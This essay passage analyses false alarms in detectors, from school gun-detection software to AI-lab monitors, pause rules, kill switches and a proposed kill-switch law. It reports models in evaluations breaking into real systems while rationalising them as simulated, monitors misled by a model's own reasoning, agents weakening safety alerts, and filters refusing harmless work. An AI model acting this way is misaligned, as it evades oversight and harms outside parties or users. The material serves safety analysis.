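The DEW Line's alarm compared one electric current with one needle. Software that looks for guns on a school's cameras can't work this way, because nobody can define "looks like a gun" as a limit on one measurement. Engineers instead train a classifier. They give a program many labelled examples, and it adjusts its calculation until its answers match the labels.

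A classifier still uses a threshold. It converts an image's pixel values into a score for each category, and the alarm sounds if the score for "gun" is high enough. Naka could calculate his circuit's false-alarm rate in advance because he knew how receiver noise behaves. But nobody has a formula for the objects that students carry, so a classifier's makers have to measure its false-alarm rate on test images, and the result holds only for scenes like those in the images.

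### Sure of the wrong answer

Many classifiers express their confidence through the softmax function, which converts the raw scores z into shares that add up to 100%:

**share of category i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(z) over all categories)**

Suppose a classifier has three categories, gun, phone and umbrella, and gives a photograph scores of 4, 1 and 0. It converts these to shares of 94%, 5% and 2%, after rounding. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would produce the same shares, because only the differences between scores matter. An object that resembles none of the three can therefore receive a 94% share for gun. Designers can add a "none of these" category, but the classifier has to learn that category from examples, and no set of examples includes every harmless object.

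Confidence can also rise as an image gets less like the training examples. When a classifier chooses between two categories, its confidence is 90% if their scores differ by about 2.2. If an unusual image shows the learned features twice as strongly, the difference may double to 4.4, which raises the confidence to 99%. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that in a common type of neural network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the confidence towards 100%.

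Even on familiar images, a classifier's confidence score depends on how common guns were in the training images. If half of those images showed guns, a well-calibrated score of 90% means the evidence is nine times as likely with a gun as without one. If only one in 1,000 of the images the classifier receives in use shows a gun, the same evidence means the chance of a gun is about 0.9%.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

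One remedy is a second detector that estimates whether the input resembles the training data and refers doubtful cases to a person. The simplest version, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested in 2017, treats low confidence in the classifier's output as a sign of unfamiliar input. This works fairly well on average, but it cannot catch the confident errors just described. Other versions measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of its training examples, or use a separate model to estimate how probable the image is.

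Probability estimates can also fail to identify unfamiliar input. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture they were trained on. Any detector of unfamiliar input also needs a threshold, so it produces false alarms and misses. The hardest cases are harmless objects that look much like the training examples of a danger. A detector may not flag a clarinet held like a rifle as unfamiliar, because it resembles the rifles in the training data.

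### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

A human check is most useful if people recognise the images that the software gets wrong. In well-known early comparisons, Robert Geirhos and colleagues had people and networks name the objects in the same degraded photographs. In 2018 they found that a network trained on images with one kind of noise could outperform people on that noise. But a network trained on images with scattered black and white dots did no better than chance on another grainy noise that looks much the same to people.

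Two years later, Geirhos and colleagues compared errors image by image. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of images by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), counting them as agreeing when both are right or both wrong. Their measure, kappa, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

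The table applies it to a machine and a human checker who each get 10% of images wrong.

| κ | Images that both get wrong | Share of the machine's errors that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row. At κ = 1 the check costs time and removes nothing.

In 2020, people and networks misread the same images only slightly more often than expected by chance, whereas networks of quite different designs tended to fail on the same images. A person was therefore a much better second opinion than another network. By 2021, the best networks matched or beat people on most sets of degraded images, but their errors still differed from people's.

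Current vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have closed much of the remaining gap in accuracy. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that newer models describe pictures much as people do, while older models' descriptions were worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones on one of two image sets. But *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared people and models on the same six chart-reading tests and found that the models' pattern of errors matched people's far less closely than one group of people's pattern matched another's.

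*DistortBench* (2026) is closer to Geirhos's subject, though it tests whether people and models can identify what is wrong with an image rather than what the image shows. People recognised the over-smoothed look of a "denoised" picture 83.3% of the time, compared with an average of 26.2% for the models. People did worst on excessive colour saturation, which they identified 25% of the time and on which models were not consistently weak. The figure for any one kind of distortion is rough because the 256 images covered 27 kinds. Still, people and models seem to have different weaknesses even where their overall scores are close, which is a reason to use one to check the other. Whether that holds for a gun detector depends on which images the person sees.

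### A snack bag and a clarinet

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged the object in his hand, and the company's reviewers looked at the image and passed it on. According to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a company spokesman blamed the lighting, the bag's colours and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looks like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of chips.

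According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two of the district's safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, drew their guns and handcuffed Allen.

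The principal had not noticed the cancellation. Maryland's inspector general for education found that users who zoomed in on the image on a phone could miss the cancellation message, The Banner reported. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general also found that the position of Allen's hand had triggered the software and that there was no evidence of racial bias, though Allen's grandfather still believes bias played a part. Allen and three other students sued the company, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert* page, their lawyers want police dispatch systems to log cancellations automatically, which would address the step that failed.

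On 9 December 2025, another gun-detection company, ZeroEyes, alerted police to a man in camouflage with a suspected rifle at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the school went into lockdown. An officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers looked at the image more closely and said the weapon might be a band instrument, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). In the band room, the officer found a student who had a clarinet and was dressed as a film character for a themed dress-up day.

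TechSpot reports that ZeroEyes trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm and employs reviewers with military or police experience. One of these reviewers approved the alert. The company denies that this was an error, saying the student was holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. The reviewer knew guns well but probably didn't know about the dress-up day, which school office staff could have explained.

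### What an alert is worth

The students allege in their lawsuit that more than 99% of the Baltimore County alerts were false. The inspector general's findings, as reported in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), are narrower. Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of the software's flags, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded over two years required a call to the police. Some of the other forwarded alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes.

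A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the county has 12 false positives a day. That fits the inspector general's finding of thousands of alerts in two years. With about 7,000 cameras, it amounts to one false alert for every 580 days that a camera runs. (The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, which would make the rate slightly lower.)

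How often a camera records a real gun is unknown. Suppose it happens on one camera-day in a million, or between two and three times a year across the county, and that the software and the reviewers catch every case. Then

**predictive value = 1 / (1 + 1,714) ≈ 0.06%**

where 1,714 is the number of false alerts in a million camera-days. If guns were ten times as common, the predictive value would still be only about 0.6%. The lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90% in Allen's case. Even if it did, that number could not have been the chance that he was armed.

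Such an alert is worth a few seconds of a safety official's time. Sending armed police on the same evidence is harder to justify, because it can get a student shot. By the cost rule, responding to a 0.06% chance of a real gun is justified only if a miss does more than about 1,700 times as much harm as a needless response. Both companies speak as though the same low threshold should apply to every step. Omnilert says that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and a ZeroEyes founder said that school officials want the alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union predicted that a reviewer who gets a computer's gun alert and has seconds to decide will err towards calling the object a gun.

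Reviewers also see a biased sample, because the only harmless images the software sends them are those that look most like guns. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor measure of how useful they are. If 12 alerts a day remain after a filter removes 96% of the software's flags, the software must produce about 300 flags a day. A reviewer who mistook 1% of harmless images for guns, independently of the software, would pass three of them. One who mistook half of the flagged images for guns would pass 150, and one who always made the same errors as the software would pass all 300.

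The actual reviewers passed about 12 a day. The district's staff found that fewer than 1% of these required a call to the police, or at most about one call every eight days. The second human check evidently did not make the same errors as the first, though part of the difference is that the district's staff applied a stricter standard.

When the software misses a gun, reviewers cannot correct the error because they never receive the image. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a classmate with a handgun that Omnilert's system had not detected. CNN reported that the shooter was too far from the cameras.

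### Real evidence, read as a simulation

Unlike the school detectors, which mistook something harmless for a danger, several language models in 2026 treated real computer systems as harmless imitations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four such incidents in September. For a set of security exercises, it had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the internet open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

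Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), largely accepted the models' written reasoning that the systems were simulated. The September assessment withdrew that explanation after researchers tested whether the models could recognise the evidence. They took each result that Claude Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed it alone to a fresh copy of the model.

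| | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence judged real when shown singly | 79% | 66% |
| Evidence judged real during the run | 1% | 31% |

(The figures for the research model cover only the period when it was deliberating about whether the internet was real.)

Part of this gap is justified, because the fresh copies had not received the instruction that made a simulation likely. But even a strong expectation should weaken as evidence against it accumulates. Suppose a model starts at a thousand to one in favour of a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet. Ten independent signs bring the odds to about even, and 20 make the real internet about a thousand times as likely as a simulation. Mythos 5 instead explained away the signs one at a time, reasoning that an elaborate simulation would include them. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown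 described something similar in the operator who expected a fighter.

Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. When edits at one point in the run made the surroundings look more real, the share of replays in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped the action, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

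"Misreading" does not fully describe the problem. Anthropic calls it biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and its attempts to read the model's internal states weakly suggest that the model had doubts it did not express. The research model behaved somewhat better, since it tested its surroundings and eventually stopped when it recognised a real company. In replays from that point, however, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

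One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The monitor relied on the account of the model it was checking, so it was bound to make the same error.

### Language models in simulated crises

Military staffs may use language models to summarise a warning or suggest responses, even where a person makes the decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models answer when the facts leave room for judgment. International relations experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and each model chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models were about a generation behind the best available in late 2026.

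The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Google's Gemini had the highest rates of both no escalation (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%). Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

For a warning system, inconsistency is the more troubling result. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a new order each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. A model whose answer varies on identical evidence adds noise, which lowers d′ whatever the threshold. Taking the majority answer from several runs would remove some of that noise but not any bias the runs share, just as voting cannot correct a common-cause failure.

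Other simulations followed a crisis over many turns. Jensen and colleagues report that the models leading opposing states in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reduced the violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier war game in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. These studies measure what models choose once a crisis is under way, not whether they can tell a false sensor warning from a true one, so they are only indirectly relevant to the case that writers on this subject cite most.

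### Would a machine have dismissed the alarm of 1983?

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI might reduce both false warnings and missed attacks because it can process so much data, but cites Stanislav Petrov's rejection of a false Soviet satellite warning as a reason for caution. It also states that Petrov did not report the warning, but in fact the alarm went up the chain automatically and he telephoned his superiors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes his rejection of the warning to his intuition and his distrust of the equipment.

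Petrov used knowledge of strategy and equipment that the Soviet computer lacked. A designer could build that knowledge into a machine, but choosing the numbers is difficult, as two invented sets show.

| | Calm assumptions | Fearful assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an American attack that night | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that a real attack would show up as five missiles | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
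| Chance of such a report from faulty equipment that night | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Resulting odds | 1,000 to 1 against an attack | 50 to 1 in favour |

Both columns apply Bayes' rule in the same way. Soviet leaders in 1983 were afraid of a surprise attack, and engineers tend to trust a system they have just put into service, so a machine built on official assumptions could easily have ended up closer to the right-hand column. Petrov was free to disagree with those assumptions, but another officer might have shared them. A person's fear can also grow during the alarm, whereas a machine's numbers stay as its designers set them.

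A trained classifier would have had a different problem, because the lighting that caused the alarm was rare and the training data might well have contained no example of it. A detector of unfamiliar input might have flagged the reading, but it would probably have flagged a real attack too, since nobody has ever recorded one. The flag therefore would not have helped the duty officer tell a false alarm from an attack.

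Today's language models have the general knowledge that the Soviet computer lacked. But asking one about a new satellite reporting five missiles proves little, because its training data includes accounts of Petrov and it can give the right answer from memory. Its answer might also depend on the wording of the question or on claims in its instructions about the equipment's reliability.

A correct response to one false alarm doesn't show that a person or a machine has good judgment. An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right about the Soviet false alarm in 1983. To estimate d′, a measure of how well someone distinguishes real signals from noise, an examiner needs the rate of hits as well as the rate of false alarms. Without real attacks, the examiner would have to measure hits using simulated ones. A model like Mythos 5 might then dismiss a simulated attack because it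 had classified the situation as an exercise.

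## Automatic halts for AI systems

Like a reactor's trip system, a monitor that can halt an AI model must either stop the work or let it continue based on indirect evidence, such as the model's actions, its written reasoning and the activity inside its network. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed devices of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called them tripwires. They would run diagnostic tests on an AI, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if they found signs of danger. The tests could examine the AI's behavior, abilities or internal processes. Bostrom regarded tripwires mainly as a temporary safeguard during development, and doubted that people could build one that would reliably constrain a machine much more intelligent than themselves.

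By 2026, laboratories had fast tripwires, which monitor a model at work and can stop it within minutes or hours, and slow ones, which test a new model's abilities over days or weeks. Most of the public detail about the fast tripwires comes from OpenAI, which expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A sensitive screen and slower reviewers

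NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises the company's description of October 2026, which has four layers:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI wants them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms.
2. A second AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
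3. If that reviewer flags something, an investigating agent checks what the task was for and reconstructs the sequence of events. It can also run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the agent's own record with network logs and other outside evidence. It then decides whether to alert a person.

The last layer provides near-independent confirmation, because a network log does not depend on the agent's account of its actions. The layers are ordered by cost. A hypothetical two-stage example shows why a sensitive screen comes first.

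Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, ten of them dangerous. A slow reviewer catches 95% of the dangerous tasks it reads and wrongly reports 0.1% of the harmless ones. The laboratory can have it read every task or only those flagged by a faster screen. A sensitive screen flags 99% of dangerous tasks and 5% of harmless ones, while a strict screen flags 80% and 0.1%.

| Arrangement | Tasks the reviewer reads | Dangerous tasks reported | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
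|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Sensitive screen, then reviewer | about 50,000 | 9.4 | 50 | 16% |
| Strict screen, then reviewer | about 1,000 | 7.6 | 1 | 88% |

The sensitive screen cuts the reviewer's work by a factor of 20 and misses almost no dangerous tasks. The strict screen's alerts are much more likely to be correct, but it discards two of the ten dangerous tasks before any later layer can check them. Ignoring the work of reviewing, the sensitive screen is better if missing a dangerous task does more than about 27 times as much harm as a false alert.

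The table overstates the reviewer's accuracy because the harmless cases that get past a screen are the ones that look most dangerous, as with the schools' gun alerts. If the reviewer wrongly reported 1% of the harmless tasks it read, the sensitive arrangement would produce 500 false alerts, and only about 2% of all its alerts would be true. That is a reason to add a third and fourth layer before waking anyone up.

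OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first screen to the next layer. In the example, this would nearly double the reviewer's work, and any one danger the screen missed would still have only about a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. The sample is more useful for measuring what the screen misses. If the screen kept missing one kind of misbehaviour in 1,000 tasks, about 50 of those tasks would reach the reviewer, and the engineers could discover the problem. The people who check gun alerts for schools have no such sample.

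The first screen is skipped for the most advanced models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and for OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they flag so much of this activity that screening it would save little.

A flag does not change the reward the model receives, and the flagged sample stays in the training data. If the monitor's reports affected training, training could gradually make them less informative. Reactor designers keep the shutdown system's sensors separate from the ordinary controls for a similar reason.

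OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the computing overhead of this reviewing at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies considerably between workloads. Inference compute is the computing that models use to produce output. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so the overall overhead is unknown. If it monitored half of its inference, its total inference compute would rise by roughly 10%.

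### Half an hour to clear an alarm

The same August statement contains a default rule for the most serious alerts. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The alternative is to pause only on proof of danger. The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence does not settle the matter in time. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are real. Within half an hour, staff clear 60 of the 90 false alerts and confirm five of the real ones. That leaves 35 unresolved alerts, of which five are real.

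| Rule | Activities paused | Needless pauses | Real dangers left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause unless the alarm is shown to be false | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Pause only on proof of danger | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With these numbers, the first rule is better if leaving a real danger running does more than six times as much harm as a needless pause. This condition is easy to meet for a training run, because engineers can usually resume it from a saved copy after losing some time and computing. By Podvig's account, the Soviet General Staff used the opposite default and waited for nuclear explosions before a launch order became possible, but both defaults favour the action that people can undo.

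The 30-minute rule still leaves the activity running while staff investigate, so it doesn't prevent harm that takes only ten minutes. It also gives people a motive to clear alarms. A research team that has waited weeks for its run may accept a harmless explanation too readily, which is a good reason to page the safety and security teams as well. By October, according to NDTV Profit, some critical alerts could automatically pause the affected work during the investigation. This solves the first problem but causes more needless pauses.

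### The alert of 20 September

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the designers already knew about this incident, and a replay of one real danger cannot show how often the system would raise false alarms.

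On 20 September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports.

The alarm was correct and prompt, but the run continued. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it did not, staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Under the August rule, staff who could not clear the alert should have paused the run within half an hour. Perhaps they took the lack of an automatic stop to mean that no stop was needed, much as FirstEnergy's operators took their silent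 alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

When the automatic trip failed at the Salem reactor, an operator shut the reactor down by hand in less than half a minute. The manual backup at OpenAI took about 300 times as long.

After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the statement in which the company gave its reasons. Its safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work was safe enough to carry out, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held. Other runs relied on the same assumptions, so stopping only the run that had set off the alarm would have left the others exposed to the same fault.

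OpenAI set two conditions for ending the pause. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and make further attempts to break its own defences. Training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, and models would train without live internet access from then on, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

This was the second pause of the summer. In August OpenAI had disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened and tested its research systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. Managers chose the August pause because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about a new model's hacking ability, rather than in response to any single alarm.

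### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code obtains a unique identification number from Control Room. If the job involves a model acting as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
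3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitor sends its number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The engine then refuses its requests.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine, so a halt does not require the job itself to obey a stop command. It chose the engine because research code changes constantly and exists in many versions, whereas all requests for output pass through a small number of uniform engines. The research program may keep running after a halt, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, but it can get no more output from the model. A halt therefore prevents further decisions by the model but does not reverse what it has already done.

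The longest delay between a stop order and the end of output is 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the engines don't have to send a huge number of requests to the central service. An engine can apparently keep using a stored permission for a short time after Control Room has withdrawn it. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35-second cache delay hardly matters for alerts that people review. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to clear the most serious alerts. If both steps took the full time, the cache delay would account for about 1% of the total. It would matter much more for an automatic stop, which doesn't wait for human review.

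Control Room is also fail-closed. If the service goes down, through a fault or an attack, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. At launch, this already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. This prevents a failure of the halting system from leaving those models running unsupervised, but it also means that one fault can stop every job at once. Control Room's own reliability therefore matters, and restarting all the jobs simultaneously would need care for the same reasons that restarting a power grid does.

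Stopping is fairly safe for research, where it mainly causes delay, but less safe for a model that millions of people or other companies' software depend on. OpenAI has so far used Control Room only for research, and has other means of taking down the models it offers to customers. Its monitoring of customers' agents is also less drastic. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, but it does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's staff.

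CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many of those halts followed false alarms. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate the predictive value of its alerts. OpenAI has disclosed some failures. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) describes one in which the company's agents weakened internal monitoring alerts while doing coding tasks.

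### Capability thresholds as slower tripwires

The slow tripwires respond to what a model could do. A laboratory sets a threshold for a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model against it, and commits to stricter safeguards or a halt if a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists such commitments to stop development as a regular feature of the companies' policies.

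OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". The company does not release a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, even if no one plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

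Test results are ambiguous. A model may fail a test for a dangerous capability because the testers did not draw out its best performance, or pass the test and still fail against a real target. Laboratories have dealt with this by acting when they cannot rule out the danger.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explained that the company could no longer clearly rule out that the model passed the threshold for these protections, though it had not determined that it did. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

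In August 2026, after several days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Work that met the requirements could continue, so the halt was only partial.

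"Cannot rule out" applies the same default as the 30-minute rule over a longer time. It makes sense while the burden of the safeguards is much smaller than the harm they might prevent. But a false alarm of this kind is hard to recognise. People can find out within minutes that a bag of chips set off a gun alert, whereas a model that never causes a disaster may have been harmless or may have been dangerous and well guarded. The laboratories therefore get little feedback on whether their thresholds are right.

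OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag a model at successive stages of training. *How we measure alignment* explains that these counts help the company decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A rising rate can reveal a problem even if no single flag is serious enough to alert anyone, just as hundreds of requests from Waymo's cars were better evidence of a power cut than any one of them. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, so a flat rate is weaker evidence of safety.

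A company that sets its own threshold for halting AI development can also move it, more easily than a reactor operator can relax a trip setting. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject while a board committee oversees them.

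### Filters against misuse

Laboratories have published more about false alarms in misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests from users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that Anthropic developed to stop Claude from giving out dangerous scientific information. The filters raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs less computing. It uses the two-stage design, in which a light classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower classifier. This system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

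At these rates, a million exchanges would produce about 3,800 extra refusals with the first version and 500 with the second. If ten of those exchanges were dangerous and both versions caught them all, about 0.3% of refusals would be justified with the first version and 2% with the second. Even with the second, most of the people refused would have done nothing wrong.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it acknowledged that its filters produced false positives. It reported that it had cut them tenfold since first describing the filters and by half since May, and it let users continue an interrupted conversation with a less capable model. That fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, so the filters can be set to a lower threshold. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, have nevertheless complained on its public issue tracker about policy errors during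 harmless work.

Such complaints cannot establish a rate, but an average rate can also hide that some users get far more false alarms than others. One refusal in 2,000 exchanges is trivial if refusals are spread evenly across users. But a biologist whose ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones might trigger the filter every day, like the one patient who set off 45% of the heart alarms that Drew and colleagues reviewed.

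### The AI Kill Switch Act

In all these cases the laboratory decides when to stop. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced a bill in the US House that would give the government a say in that decision. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the bill's terms.

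The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company running them offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce the system's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut it down completely. It might also have to move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

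The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a serious incident had occurred. Some triggers are outcomes, such as ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage from conduct that nobody intended. Others are warning signs, including an AI that sabotages an instruction to shut down, conceals its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the company would carry it out itself. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. A company that defied an order could be fined $20 million a day. At that rate, the smallest company covered would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days.

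Deaths and damage are comparatively clear evidence, but a halt triggered by them comes after the harm. The warning signs come earlier, but an official would have to infer from a machine's behaviour what its goals are or whether it is concealing something. In September, that kind of judgment took OpenAI's staff more than half an hour with all the records in front of them.

PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists the bill as H.R. 9917 and still in committee. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu argued in August that Congress needed to pass it in 2026 because AI systems were already breaking into other companies. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

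### Who should be able to order a halt?

The case for outside authority rests largely on who is harmed by each error. A needless halt mostly hurts the laboratory, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. The threshold for stopping that best serves the laboratory is therefore higher than the one that best serves the public. The same kind of conflict leads Virginia's data centres to disconnect too readily, because the consequences fall on the grid. Lieu also wants the government to have clear authority and a known process before an emergency, so that officials do not have to improvise.

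Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, gives the main objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Thierer thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the law quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and that officials are more likely to use it wrongly or create new problems. A legal minimum might also become "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies no longer trying to exceed it. The article also warns of harm to competition and national security.

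The objection about speed is strong, because the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, whereas OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to clear an alarm. Unless a company or a victim reported the danger sooner, an order could only limit it after it had been unfolding for days. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have triggered the emergency powers, because it happened during a test and the bill mostly covers conduct outside structured testing.

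The objection about misuse is harder to assess because there is no record of such orders. Requiring orders to be proportionate reduces the harm of a mistaken order, since slowing a system or disabling one ability disrupts its users less than a shutdown. But the officials who issue an order would also judge whether it is proportionate, and a company that disagreed would have to comply while it appealed.

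Neither objection is a strong argument against requiring companies to be able to stop their systems. OpenAI expected its September run to stop by itself and did not learn otherwise until the danger was real. Plant engineers test shut-off valves on a schedule to find any that have seized. A law requiring regular tests of the off switch for AI systems would help even if no official ever ordered a halt.
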